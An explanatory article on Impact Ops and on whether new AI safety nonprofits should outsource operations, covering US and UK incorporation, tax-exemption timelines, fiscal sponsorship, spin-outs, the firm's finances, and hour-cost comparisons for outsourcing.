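# Impact Ops and the case for outsourcing operations at new AI safety organizations

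## What a new organization has to set up, and who can do it

Impact Ops is a consultancy that has sold finance, recruitment and legal setup services to nonprofits since April 2023. Many of its clients work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some founders and advisers tell people starting AI safety organizations to buy services like these from the first day, rather than do the work themselves or hire someone for it.

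Operations is the work that lets an organization function, as distinct from the research, policy or teaching it exists to do. Part of it is back-office work, which people in the field sometimes call "hard ops". This work follows rules and includes bookkeeping, payroll, tax, contracts, compliance and filings, as well as nearly everything else the law requires of a new organization. An accountant can prepare a tax return without knowing anything about machine learning, because whether the return is correct doesn't depend on what the organization studies. Senior operations roles, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff or director of operations, combine management with strategy. Someone in one of these roles might have to decide whether the group can afford another researcher, or how to handle a conflict between the researchers it has. The University of San Diego's *How to Become a Nonprofit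 Operations Manager or Director* similarly distinguishes managers, who handle daily tasks, from directors, who plan and set policy.

### From a promised grant to a first payday

Two researchers in Berkeley who want to study deception in language models might have a foundation's promise of $300,000 for their first year but no legal entity to receive it. The Nonprofit Operations Playbook, which Impact Ops wrote for the Astera Institute, a science funder, is a free guide to their next steps. Astera Institute's *How to start a nonprofit* (2025), the post that launched the playbook, says it was created because founders could find plenty of advice on mission and fundraising but had to search across the internet for answers about tax status and boards. Impact Ops sells these services, so it has some reason to make the work look hard, and the government's figures are a better guide to times and costs.

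Founders first choose a legal form and a state to incorporate in. Almost all operating charities in the US are nonprofit corporations or trusts, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner, and a research group will normally choose the corporation. Many new nonprofits pick Delaware. Astera Institute's *Choose a state*, a chapter of the playbook, says they do so because Delaware has lighter compliance rules than California or New York and doesn't require charities to register with the state before asking for donations. Founders don't have to live in the state they choose, but a pair who work in Berkeley would save less than these rules suggest. A Delaware corporation with staff in California generally has to register there too, as an out-of-state corporation and as an employer, and it also needs a registered agent in Delaware to receive official mail.

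Registration is quick. The founders check that their name is free, draft articles of incorporation and bylaws, recruit a board and hold a first meeting. At that meeting, according to a checklist from the charity A Well-Fed World, the board adopts the bylaws, elects directors, sets the accounting year, approves a bank account and decides who may sign for the organization. The founders then file the articles with the state and ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, for an employer identification number. Board members carry legal responsibility, according to the Legal Aid Society's guide for founders (2025). In most nonprofits they can also dismiss the founders who recruited them, so the board is more than a formality, though it is easy to treat it as one and fill it with friends.

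The group also needs 501(c)(3) status, which exempts it from federal income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The shorter application, Form 1023-EZ, is two pages long and costs $275. The full Form 1023 has 14 pages, sometimes with 11 more of schedules, and costs $600. These fees come from the IRS's *Form 1023 and 1023-EZ*, and the accounting firm RSM reported no change for 2026 in its *2026 annual revenue procedures for exempt organizations* (2026).

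The difference in time between the two forms matters, while the difference in fees hardly does. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of short applications within 22 days, or within 120 days if a reviewer wanted more information, and 80% of full applications within 191 days. The full form also takes longer to prepare. Wegner CPAs' *Form 1023 and Form 1023-EZ FAQs* estimates 20 to 50 hours for the full form and its attachments, and about an hour for the short form once the information is ready.

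Our two researchers can't use the short form. It is open only to organizations with yearly receipts of $50,000 or less and assets of $250,000 or less, as the IRS official Lough explained in *Streamlining the 1023* (2022). Applying before the grant arrives wouldn't help, because the worksheet in the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023-EZ* (2015) requires applicants to project their receipts for the current year and the next two, and one ordinary salary would put them over the limit. Lough reported that more than 65% of about 110,000 requests in the 2021 fiscal year came in on the short form, so a founder who asks around will hear of charities that got their status in a few weeks. Those charities were very small, and almost no group that employs researchers will qualify for the short form.

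Two rules make the wait for tax exemption easier. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023-EZ* (2025), an organization that applies within 27 months of its founding has its exemption dated back to the founding, and the same holds for the full form. Organizations that use the full form can also ask the IRS to review their application early. The IRS's *Applying for exemption* counts a pending grant as a good reason if losing it would hurt the organization's ability to keep operating. The founders have to name the funder, state the amount, describe the harm and give the date on which the money will go elsewhere, so a grant with a firm deadline helps their request more than one without. The IRS may still refuse.

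A foundation can also pay before the status comes through if it monitors the spending and reports on it to the IRS, a procedure called expenditure responsibility. Not every funder will take on this extra work.

Meanwhile, the group needs a bank account, and someone has to keep books from the first transaction. The group also has to file a yearly return from the start, even while its application is pending. The IRS warns that an organization automatically loses its exemption if it fails to file for three years in a row. Next, the group needs to set up payroll. A payroll company will usually work out the local taxes, but it won't catch an error of judgment such as treating a full-time researcher as a contractor, which can leave the group owing back wages and fines. Finally, the group needs written policies on conflicts of interest, expenses and staff conduct. The playbook saves time here because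 it includes templates for a budget, the incorporation papers and a staff handbook.

The setup isn't expensive. In *How to Start a Nonprofit Organization*, Harbor Compliance offers to do all the paperwork for $1,699 and up, plus filing fees, which is well under 1% of the $300,000 grant. The half-year wait is the bigger problem, and the most a firm can do about it is help write a good request for faster processing.

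In England and Wales, the Charity Commission registers charities for free. A group can register as a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form that is created by the registration itself, so one application covers much of what an American group needs two applications to do. The group then applies separately to HMRC, the tax authority, for tax relief. Trustees, the equivalent of board members, normally serve unpaid, so a founder who wants a salary usually has to stay off the board.

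### Four ways to get it done

The founders can do all this themselves or hire someone to do it. They can run the project inside an existing charity, which is called fiscal sponsorship (or "fiscal hosting" in Britain). They can set up their own organization and pay an outside firm, called an operations support provider, to handle the tasks. Or they can start inside an incubator, which helps start new projects that later become independent.

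| Route | Who holds the money and the liability | How the project pays | How soon it can spend a grant | Control it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it yourself, or hire | The new organization | Founders' hours, later a salary | Usually after tax status, so six months or more | None |
| Fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | A share of income, roughly 6–20% | Soon after the sponsor accepts it | Final say on spending and hiring; ownership of data and intellectual property |
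| Operations support provider | The new organization | An hourly or flat fee | No sooner than by doing it yourself | Little, beyond fitting in with the provider's procedures |
| Incubator | The incubator at first if the project starts as its programme; otherwise the new organization | Varies; often the incubator's donors bear the cost | Quickly inside the incubator's own legal body | Varies; often name and strategy in the early months |

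Only sponsorship and incubators that take a project into their own legal entity avoid the IRS queue. This is their main appeal to people who already have a grant. The San Francisco Office of Economic and Workforce Development suggests a sponsor to founders who want to begin work immediately.

Under the usual arrangement, which lawyers call Model A, the project has no legal existence of its own. The foundation pays its grant to the sponsor, the two researchers become the sponsor's employees, and the sponsor's board oversees their work. According to the Astera Institute's playbook chapter on the subject, the sponsor also legally owns any data or intellectual property the project produces, which for a research group means its code, its datasets and any models it trains. In exchange, the sponsor takes on most of the legal burden, though founders who break the sponsorship agreement may still be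 personally liable.

Sponsors tend to be cautious because a lawsuit over one project can drain the charity that holds every other project's money. A sponsor may therefore want to approve travel, contracts and new hires that founders could decide on quickly by themselves. Some nonprofits can sponsor foreign staff for H-1B visas, the main US work visa for specialists, outside the annual quota, and the Astera Institute advises projects to check whether a sponsor has done so before. The project's mission also has to overlap with the sponsor's, or the IRS may conclude that the sponsor is only passing money through.

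Sponsors often charge 6–10% of a project's income. The Astera Institute gives a higher range, 10–20%, and says some charge more. Part of the difference is probably that some sponsors charge more because they provide help well beyond basic accounting. On the $300,000 grant, the fee would be $18,000 at 6% and $60,000 at 20%. The $600 fee for Form 1023 is a one-time payment, but a sponsor takes its percentage of every grant, however little work the grant adds. If the researchers win another $500,000 to rent computing power, a sponsor charging 10% collects $50,000 for handling what may be only a few extra invoices. A founder who expects large computing grants should ask about a cap or a lower rate before signing.

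Founders who hire an operations support provider remain in charge and liable. If the provider files a return late, the organization owes the penalty and its board has to answer for it. The provider offers "fractional" help, meaning some hours a month from a bookkeeper or payroll specialist when there isn't enough work for a full-time employee. This also gives the founders more time for research, which is the main argument for hiring a provider early. Providers can start during the IRS waiting period, which is a sensible use of that time because the bank account, books and policies need to be ready when the money arrives.

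Several organizations offer these services to AI safety projects:

- Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has sponsored outside projects and sold them operations support through its Special Projects team.
- Players Philanthropy Fund is a general-purpose fiscal sponsor, which the playbook names alongside Rethink Priorities.
- Ashgro has specialized in sponsoring AI safety projects.
- Impact Ops works for organizations that have, or want, their own legal identity.
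- WorkStream Nonprofit provides back-office support to small nonprofits in the same circles.
- Jitasa does nonprofit bookkeeping on a large scale, for more than a thousand organizations.
- Catalyze Impact has run an incubation programme for new AI safety research organizations.

### Leaving a sponsor

Sponsorship is easy to enter but slow to leave. The fullest account of a departure, or spin-out, in this community is Balderson (2026), *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project (From Hive to Sentient Futures)*, which is written from the sponsor's side. Sentient Futures, a project on AI and animals, began as a programme of Hive, a small animal-advocacy charity, and became independent about a year and a half later. Hive first meant to keep the project for the long term, but experienced operations people persuaded it not to. They said that long-term sponsorship is heavy work for a small charity,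 is hard to govern, and leaves everyone unsure who owns what. Founders who ask a friendly charity to host them for a while seldom think about this burden on the sponsor.

Sentient Futures took about nine months to become fully independent of Hive after the decision to separate. Hive began with a Model A arrangement, then moved to something closer to regranting, passing money on to Sentient Futures while it waited for its own 501(c)(3) status. The teams had to split their email, files, passwords and databases. Sentient Futures could not get software discounts until the IRS added it to the public register, which can take one or two months. Some funders could not tell whether they were dealing with one organization or two, and Hive had added to the confusion by advertising Sentient Futures jobs under its own branding. Both teams had help from operations professionals, but the separation still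 took far more effort than they had expected.

Balderson thinks that many projects could leave their sponsor in three to five months, and advises doing so early: "If you are already debating whether it's time, it probably is." This is one case, and the advice is for charities that sponsor projects as a sideline. A professional sponsor has staff and contracts for this work, so it should find it easier both to host projects and to separate from them.

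The shorter timetable also depends on the tax form. The Astera Institute likewise suggests planning three to six months ahead, but it notes that some sponsors will transfer a project's remaining money only to another 501(c)(3) organization. A project with two salaries needs the full Form 1023, which at 191 days can take longer than the three to six months planned. Founders who want to take their balance with them would be safer incorporating and applying while still with the sponsor, perhaps a year before they leave. They will also need money to pay for their own bookkeeping, insurance and filings from the day they leave.

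## What Impact Ops does and how it is funded

The three founders of Impact Ops had worked at EV Ops, the operations arm of Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures is a pair of British and American charities that housed several of the main organizations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. EV Ops began as a two-person team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and later served other projects in the same group, such as the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Effective Ventures describes the team's work as everything from accounting, payroll and visas to running offices. The work also includes fiscal sponsorship.

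When the founders announced their own agency in 2023, a reader asked whether it was EV Ops under a new name. Impact Ops replied that it was a separate organization that would work for projects across the wider community, whereas EV Ops supported projects inside Effective Ventures. Impact Ops also doesn't act as a fiscal sponsor, the legal role Effective Ventures had for its projects.

A few of Impact Ops' early clients were still Effective Ventures projects, including Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The firm also named as clients the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, and METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do.

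### Six services

Impact Ops sells six services, and clients ask most often for finance, recruitment and entity setup. The volumes below and most details of the cases that follow come from the review of its first two years that Impact Ops published in 2025. They are the firm's own account of its work, and it selected the cases and the testimonials that go with them.

| Service | What the client brings | What Impact Ops does | Volume by 2025 |
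|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Its transactions, grants and spending plans | Keeps the books, prepares budgets, reports on each fund | 25+ organizations |
| Recruitment | A vacancy | Finds candidates and runs the hiring round | 80+ rounds |
| Entity setup | A project that wants its own legal body | Registers it and sets up accounts, payroll and other basics | 15+ projects |
| Due diligence | A donor, grantee or partner it wants to check | Searches for risks in their background | 80+ subjects |
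| Operations audit | An existing organization, perhaps changing leaders | Reviews how it runs and recommends changes | 4 audits |
| Systems | Scattered databases and repetitive tasks | Builds databases and automates the tasks | 22 systems |

The largest entity setup in the review was for Giving What We Can, when it left Effective Ventures. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become independent, which created a need for work that Impact Ops' founders knew how to do. Impact Ops set up an accounting structure for new British and American entities and obtained a licence for the British one to sponsor work visas. It arranged for staff in other countries to work through an employer of record, a company that employs people for an organization that has no legal entity where they live. It also set up systems for taking donations and making grants. Giving What We Can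 completed the move on 31 August 2024, about eight months after announcing it.

CEA has been slower to spin out than Giving What We Can. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), CEA reported that it was still part of Effective Ventures and that its spin-out had taken longer than planned. CEA is much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much time Impact Ops saved Giving What We Can. Luke Freeman, who ran Giving What We Can at the time, said they "really couldn't have done this without them."

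The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, had complicated books and wanted a simple view of them. A charity can have plenty in the bank and still be short of money for rent if donors have restricted most of it to particular projects. Impact Ops took over the daily bookkeeping and built a dashboard that showed the balance of each fund and how long the money would last. Jeffrey Poche, then the think tank's operations manager, said this gave it a nearly live picture of its finances and freed up staff time.

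Impact Ops ran hiring for a senior technology policy specialist, an executive assistant and an operations manager at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva nonprofit that works on international AI governance. The review describes the result as "a new high-quality team member", so it is unclear whether the institute filled all three jobs. Similarly, the total of 80 hiring rounds doesn't show how many lasting hires resulted, since a round can end without a hire or with someone who leaves after six months.

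The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, asked Impact Ops for an audit before a new operations director arrived and the institute's leadership changed. Impact Ops examined the institute's legal structure, governance, finances, systems, HR and culture and wrote a report with recommendations. Michael Page, the institute's chief executive at the time, called the report invaluable. Impact Ops says the institute became more efficient but doesn't say by how much.

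Impact Ops says it hasn't put much effort into measuring its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what its clients achieved and what they would have achieved without it. It has relied on the market instead, reasoning that clients who get good value will return and recommend it to others. Repeat business is decent evidence that clients are satisfied, but weaker evidence that they got more for their money than they would have from an ordinary accountant or a part-time hire, because few will have tried the alternatives.

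### HR and legal work

Impact Ops planned to sell HR support and administration of Salesforce, a customer database, but changed its plans in 2024 after learning what clients would buy. It has since returned to HR. *Operations Specialist (US)*, an Impact Ops job advertisement from mid-2026, describes a role handling new starters and leavers, employment policies, benefits and payroll for a group of American clients. The audits also cover HR.

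The same employee would manage nearly all of the setup our two Berkeley researchers face, from incorporation to the first payroll. The job also includes helping projects leave a fiscal sponsor by moving their staff, grants and assets to a new entity.

The six services do not include legal advice. The specialist coordinates with outside attorneys and keeps filings on schedule. Founders would still want a lawyer for questions such as whether they can safely dismiss an employee or who owns code that a researcher wrote under a previous sponsor.

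Finding the right lawyer can be hard too. In *EA needs consultancies* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy (the large funder now called Coefficient Giving) wanted lawyers who would estimate how big each risk was. Lawyers more often advise clients to minimize every risk. Open Philanthropy hired its own counsel partly for this reason, but a group of two or three people can't afford to do that.

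### Living on fees

Impact Ops is a private company, Impact Operations Limited, not a charity. It started with a loan and has since relied on client fees instead of raising money from donors each year. It took in over $1 million in its first two years. That averages about $20,000 for each of 50 clients, a small expense for organizations that typically spend around $1 million a year. The firm doesn't seem to charge every client the same. Its September 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Recruitment Specialist*, lists negotiating "progressive fee structures" among the recruiter's duties.

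The company's filed accounts support the claim that it can cover its costs, though only just. Endole's *Impact Operations Limited*, a summary of public company records, shows that the firm had about £175,000 in assets at the end of January 2025, with liabilities only £194 lower. A year earlier, it had owed about £51,000 more than it owned. It made up its early losses in the second year but still carried debt. In the review, Impact Ops said it was working towards repaying its startup capital later in 2025. That September, the company cleared two charges, which are claims that a lender registers against a company's assets. This is consistent with the loan having been repaid.

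The accounts list three employees, while the review gives a team size of 11, most likely because many of the others were contractors or worked through employers abroad.

Impact Ops also says it wants to remain employee-owned. Endole lists four shareholders, so most of the staff probably own no shares. It lists only one person with significant control, the co-founder and chief executive Joshua Axford. Companies House's *IMPACT OPERATIONS LIMITED* listed Axford, Sara Elsholz and Andrew Leeke as directors in 2024. Elsholz and Leeke stepped down in 2025.

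Fees give Impact Ops some independence, which it has used to turn away clients whose plans for doing good it found unconvincing. But its clients typically depend on a major donor such as Open Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and pay its fees from those grants. If the big funders cut back, Impact Ops would lose income soon after its clients did. The firm has also found it hard to fit free help for the community around paid work, though the Astera Institute paid for the playbook.

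Muehlhauser had worried in 2021 about whether a firm like this would find enough work. He argued for consultancies on the grounds that one organization's needs rise and fall, but the combined needs of many can be steady enough to keep specialists employed full-time. He was confident that this held for commissioned research, because Open Philanthropy alone wanted more of it than anyone could supply. He thought founders planning to offer one-off projects, ongoing services or loans of staff probably needed clearer evidence of demand before they started. He made a partial exception for ongoing services, because a client that needs bookkeeping this month will need it again next month, and two or three such clients might be enough to justify a full-time job.

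Impact Ops' finance work fits that exception. Most of the rest of its business is projects, which Muehlhauser was less sure about. A client registers a legal entity once and may go a year between hiring rounds. Even so, 80 rounds in two years is more than three a month, so combined demand from clients has kept at least a small recruitment team busy. This is good evidence against the worry about demand, but Impact Ops has operated mostly while interest in AI safety was growing, so it is unclear how it would do in a slump.

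Muehlhauser also thought that some services, perhaps including accounting, didn't require any knowledge of effective altruism, and that ordinary firms could provide them. This is more awkward for Impact Ops, because bookkeeping gives it some of its steadiest work and is also where knowing the community helps least. The firm's best answer is that it serves many similar organizations and can reuse what it learns. Someone who has set up reporting for a dozen grant-funded research groups should need less explanation from the next one.

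### More work for AI safety groups

The founders didn't set out to serve AI safety in particular. In the 2025 review, Impact Ops said that many, but not most, of its clients worked on global catastrophic risks, which also include pandemics. Others worked on global health or on persuading people to give more effectively. About half had been running for three years or less. The typical client had around ten staff, and budgets ranged from $300,000 to $5 million, so our two researchers would be at the bottom of the range.

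Its job advertisements put more emphasis on AI safety over the same year. In March 2025 Impact Ops described its clients as high-impact nonprofits. By September it said that many of them worked on AI safety, alignment and governance, and it wanted a recruiter to specialize in the field. That autumn it advertised for a chief of staff and mentioned a "particular focus on supporting AI safety organizations."

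These advertisements are written to attract applicants, and they don't show what share of the clients work on AI. A June 2026 post by Impact Ops lists vacancies at five clients, three of which work on AI: the Simon Institute, the Cambridge talent programme ERA, and Principles of Intelligence, which was hiring researchers to study the inner workings of AI models. The other two work on alternatives to meat and on childhood lead poisoning. Impact Ops was also advertising again for a senior AI safety recruiter, either because it needed a second one or because it had struggled to fill the job.

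In the same post, Impact Ops said it supports about 40 organizations, compared with the "50+ active clients" in the review. Elsewhere in the review, it said it had supported 50+ organizations since it was founded, so the earlier figure may have included former clients, and the number of active clients may not have fallen.

Two of the AI safety vacancies were for operations staff, so these clients were using an outside firm to help build their own operations teams. ERA wanted a director of operations, on a salary of £80,000 to £100,000, to take charge of finance, compliance and visas as it grew to 15 or 20 people. The Simon Institute, which had already used Impact Ops to search for an operations manager, now wanted a specialist for its internal tools and HR administration.

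Impact Ops also uses AI in its own work. It reports "notable success" in accounting with tools such as Briefcase, which automates bookkeeping, and it uses AI to lower the price of its background checks on donors. It asked its new recruiter to try out AI hiring tools and its chief of staff to spread AI tools throughout the organization. It hasn't published figures for the hours saved or the mistakes made. Cheaper bookkeeping should help it serve more clients with the same staff, but clients can buy the same tools, and some may decide to do the work themselves.

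### SparkWell

Since Impact Ops can't receive a grant on a project's behalf, it has little to offer founders who aren't ready for a legal entity. It helped develop SparkWell, an accelerator for these founders run by the charity Anti Entropy, which acts as a temporary fiscal sponsor. Projects join for 6, 12 or 24 months to test their ideas and get advice on operations, then become independent. Anti Entropy charges 7% of the money they raise. A grant from EA Funds helped pay for the programme's materials. Anti Entropy announced SparkWell in 2025 with six projects, including AI Safety Brazil, which aims to build expertise on AI safety and governance in Brazil's government and civil society. The *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, still listed Anti Entropy as a sponsor in March 2026.

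SparkWell pays Impact Ops for bookkeeping, and any project that graduates from SparkWell will need help setting up an entity, which Impact Ops sells. Axford advises SparkWell, and Leeke joined it after leaving Impact Ops. One reader of the announcement asked why two of the three people on the SparkWell team were also involved in such a similar organization. Axford answered that founders should go to SparkWell to test an idea under a temporary sponsor, and to Impact Ops once they have decided to set up an entity or already have one.

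Jeffrey Poche, the third member of the team, oversees both SparkWell and Anti Entropy. He also supplied two of the testimonials in Impact Ops' review, both about work for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The praise may be deserved, but a founder checking references would benefit from calling a client with no other ties to the firm.

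## Why founders are told to outsource early, and when it fails

The clearest first-hand account from a founder who took the advice to outsource early comes from Alfie Lamerton, who founded the AI safety organization Formation Research. He needed about nine months of full-time work to make solid progress on it. He estimates that legal and administrative work took only about 5% of his time, and he credits BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and Impact Ops for this. In mid-2026, he advised other founders to outsource this work too.

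MATS's profile *Alfie Lamerton* lists Lamerton as founder and research lead. He first encountered BlueDot through its 2024 course, and in his Manifund funding appeal, *Minimising Lock-In Risk*, he reported £4,000 of organisational support from BlueDot that September. BlueDot hosted him for eight weeks in a shared London office and introduced him to Impact Ops. Impact Ops guided him through fiscal sponsorship and the later spin-out, administered grants and handled contracts.

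Lamerton spent the rest of his time looking for a research topic. His *Why Formation Research is working on secret loyalties* (2026) describes experiments that lasted from a day to several months. He settled on AI systems that covertly serve one person or a small group. He found the project largely through conversations with other researchers, which a provider could not have had for him.

Five percent of a 40-hour week is two hours, or roughly 80 hours over nine months. Lamerton thinks the work would have taken much longer without help, but he doesn't estimate how much longer or say what the help cost. He also had no staff to pay or manage, which keeps paperwork light. Formation Research was still recruiting its founding team when he wrote, so it was too early to tell whether the time he saved had improved the organization.

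### Three arguments for buying help

Lamerton's case illustrates the argument that founders' time is scarce. Each hour a founder spends registering for payroll is taken from research that perhaps nobody else would do. A coach of AI safety founders put this bluntly in August 2025: "Don't. Do. Things. Yourself." In the coach's view, a founder's job is to build a team or system that does the work, and the only skill they need for this is hiring. Sometimes a founder can pay for a service or find a tool instead of hiring.

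The coach adds that managers don't need to know how to do the work they manage, since the founders of big technology companies know less about HR than their HR staff do. This advice is a poor guide for a two-person organization because a large company has several people who can spot an HR mistake, while a founder with one outside bookkeeper may have nobody to check the books.

Two well-known AI research groups have described similar savings. Epoch studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In testimonials on Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* page, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says the support freed "hundreds of hours", and Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says it let the group launch "far more quickly" than it could have alone. A leader at Rethink Priorities has guessed that the support also saved Epoch at least a year, because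 Epoch didn't have to hire a chief operating officer and file its own paperwork before growing.

The seller chose these testimonials. Rethink Priorities was also the fiscal sponsor of both groups, so some of the time they saved came from using its tax-exempt status, which Impact Ops can't offer. Rethink Priorities typically charges new projects 14% or more, which would be at least $42,000 on our Berkeley researchers' $300,000 grant. By the end of 2025, the team had received 195 expressions of interest but had supported only 15 projects.

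A different argument is that several part-time specialists can do better work than one generalist. A Rethink Priorities employee gives the example of an organization that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job. It could hire one person or buy 500 hours each from specialists in compliance, finance, HR and recruitment. Few candidates are good at all four, and those who are tend to be expensive. The specialists might also finish in 5–15% fewer hours, though the employee calls this figure "highly variable and speculative."

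This saving is too small to show that outsourcing is cheaper. Parallax, an AI safety research group, offered a founding operations manager in London or elsewhere in Europe a salary of $60,000, according to the *Opportunities Board*, a listing of effective altruism jobs. If the specialists needed 1,800 hours, they would have to charge less than about $33 an hour to cost less than that. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a range of $118,000 to $150,000 for the San Francisco Bay Area. Against that salary, the specialists could charge up to $66–83 an hour.

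In 2025 one consultancy for nonprofits charged at least $45 an hour for an executive assistant, and experienced accountants and recruiters usually cost more. An organization with 2,000 hours of work would probably pay more for four specialists than for one employee, so the quality of their work would have to justify the expense. The case for outsourcing is much stronger for a group that needs 300 hours, because it is hard to find a good employee who wants a job that small.

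Specialists can also spread the cost of better methods across many clients, as one reader of Impact Ops' launch announcement pointed out. A group that runs payroll for three people has little reason to improve its payroll system.

The remaining argument is that mistakes have serious consequences. A founder may sign a large contract without understanding what it commits the group to, or file a tax return based on badly kept books. A poorly run hiring round can lead to legal trouble. Specialists are more likely to notice these problems because they have seen them before.

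The value of this depends on how likely the mistakes are. Suppose a founder working alone has a 5% chance each year of making a $30,000 mistake, and a specialist cuts that to 1%. That saves the organization an average of $1,200 a year, which might pay for a lawyer to review its employment contracts but not for a monthly retainer. Losing tax exemption would cost far more than $30,000, but a calendar reminder to file the annual return is enough to prevent automatic revocation.

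### The price of a founder's hour

Founders can compare these options by working out what they pay for each hour they get back:

**price per founder hour regained = annual fee ÷ (hours of administration without help − hours still spent with help)**

Suppose our two researchers would spend a combined 500 hours on administration in their first year. A provider charges $20,000 and reduces this to 100 hours, so they regain 400 hours at $50 each. If each researcher costs the group $120,000 for 2,000 hours of work, an hour of their time costs $60, and the provider is narrowly worth the fee. To break even, they have to regain at least 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

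The table varies these numbers. The hours and fees are illustrative, except for the $3,600 fee, which is based on a bookkeeping plan that the consultancy mentioned above advertised starting at $300 a month.

| Situation | Annual cost | Hours without help | Hours still spent | Price per hour regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider in a busy first year | $20,000 | 500 | 100 | $50 |
| Same work, higher fee | $40,000 | 500 | 100 | $100 |
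| Provider needs a lot of briefing | $20,000 | 500 | 300 | $100 |
| Simple organization | $20,000 | 200 | 80 | $167 |
| Bookkeeping only | $3,600 | 100 | 30 | $51 |
| Full-time hire, small group | $60,000 | 500 | 100 | $150 |
| Full-time hire, larger group | $130,000 | 2,000 | 150 | $70 |

Doubling the fee would change the answer, and so would having to spend 300 hours on administration instead of 100. Founders are much more likely to ask about the fee than the hours before they sign. For the small group, the full-time hire looks worse in the table than it would be in practice, because the employee would have most of the year left for other work, such as running events or looking after an office.

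The figure of $60 an hour is also open to dispute. A founder's salary is probably a low estimate of what an hour is worth if nobody else could do the research. At $150 an hour, every provider in the table is worth the money except the one working for the simple organization. Much of the disagreement about outsourcing may be about this number. Founders who value their hours highly should also consider how they would spend the ones they regain, since some would go to email rather than research.

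### Where the advice goes wrong

A $20,000 fee is about 7% of a $300,000 budget but 40% of a $50,000 one. A group that small would do better to buy only bookkeeping, or nothing, especially since an American group of that size can usually apply for tax exemption on the IRS's short form. Even a fuller setup can be manageable. One founder of a British charity estimated that, with a knowledgeable lawyer from the start, the whole process would have taken less than ten hours of work and a few months of waiting. So an hour or two of advice at the right moment may give a founder most of the benefit of a long contract.

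Briefing an outside provider also takes time, because the provider needs clear instructions, access to files and some idea of the organization's plans. Using four separate specialists makes this harder. When the organization hires a researcher, the recruiter has to tell the payroll specialist the start date, the accountant needs to know which grant pays the salary, and someone has to check the visa. If the specialists don't talk to each other, the founder has to relay all this information. A single provider that covers several functions can coordinate the work itself, which is a good reason to choose a firm like Impact Ops over four freelancers.

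Outsourcing operations also makes the group more dependent on one firm. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, treats everyone on its team as a generalist. A staff member there has written that when team leaders said operations wasn't their responsibility, there was often a disaster somewhere that they couldn't fix. If the operations person then leaves, the founders may be left with "a shell of an org" that nobody understands.

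This warning is mainly about co-founders and permanent employees, and the writer doesn't think it applies to short-term contractors. Contractors are also usually easier to replace than employees. But a firm that has kept a group's books for three years is more like a permanent employee than a short-term contractor. Founders can limit the risk by keeping the bank and payroll accounts in the organization's name, having the provider write down its procedures, and reading the monthly figures themselves.

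Impact Ops and Jitasa both keep books for separate organizations, so the same leader at Rethink Priorities goes too far in arguing that a provider can't offer much help with HR, legal work or finance unless the client is legally part of the provider's organization. But a separate organization can't stop thinking about these things altogether, because its board is still responsible for them.

A provider can write the agenda and prepare the accounts, but board members have to read them and decide what to do. Lamerton built his board himself, first asking people he knew to act as unofficial trustees, who met quarterly for about an hour and occasionally reviewed a document. When he needed legal trustees, he invited the same people, and some accepted. By then he knew whose advice was useful, which is a better basis for choosing a board than a provider's list of names.

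Hiring researchers is another job that a founder can only partly hand over. Draganov and Robertson (2026), in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, describe building a team at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit. They paid 50 applicants about $200 each to write a research proposal in four hours, then graded the proposals without seeing the applicants' names. Draganov thought they could have judged research ability about as well from this test and the references alone. An outside recruiter could have sent the invitations, paid the applicants and removed the names, but someone who knew the field had to write the test and grade the proposals.

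Many of the people who recommend outsourcing also sell it. The 2,000-hour example comes from someone who disclosed that they work for a team that sells operations support. A consultant who sells training to nonprofits with operational problems graded the operations of 41 nonprofits and found only a quarter excellent. The same consultant advised organizations not to start with a full-time hire.

The consultant also cites a study drawn from 454 nonprofits, in which those that received "capacity-building support" grew more than those that didn't. This study at least makes a comparison, but building an organization's own capacity is different from paying a firm to do its work, and a nonprofit can grow without doing more good. Lamerton's account is more convincing because he was a customer, though he had nothing to compare his experience with.

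### Hiring someone to own operations

A 2026 post on the mistakes new AI safety organizations make in their first year recommends hiring one person to build and run the organization, so that the founder is free to do research. It was written by someone who has spent 12 years building operations for young nonprofits in other fields. According to the post, founders put off creating a board and basic policies until a crisis forces them to, and they neglect compliance because nobody sees it. They don't regularly decide who does what and by when, so every question goes through them. When they hire, they fill the most visible gap, but a researcher who founds an organization often most needs someone to take over operations.

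An outside firm can handle compliance and draft policies, but will find it much harder to stop every question from going through the founder, because that requires noticing when two colleagues are waiting for each other. The post is right about this problem, and a founder who expects outsourced bookkeeping to bring order to the team will be disappointed.

The writer, who admits to being new to AI safety, did some of the earlier work as a fractional chief operating officer, so the person in charge of operations doesn't have to be a full-time employee. In a group of three, it could be a founder who likes operations work. Handing over the role completely also has risks, as Lightcone has warned.

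Organizations often combine outsourcing with in-house hiring. Forethought had 15 staff when it advertised for a second person on its operations team. The duties include managing outsourced payroll and bookkeeping, as well as the office, cybersecurity and research retreats. Forethought outsources rule-bound tasks and hires people for work that depends on knowing the staff. Having a parent organization doesn't remove the need for in-house staff either. Draganov and Robertson's team of eight was part of Arcadia Impact, but when they wrote, it was already looking for a programme manager and someone to share communications and operations work.

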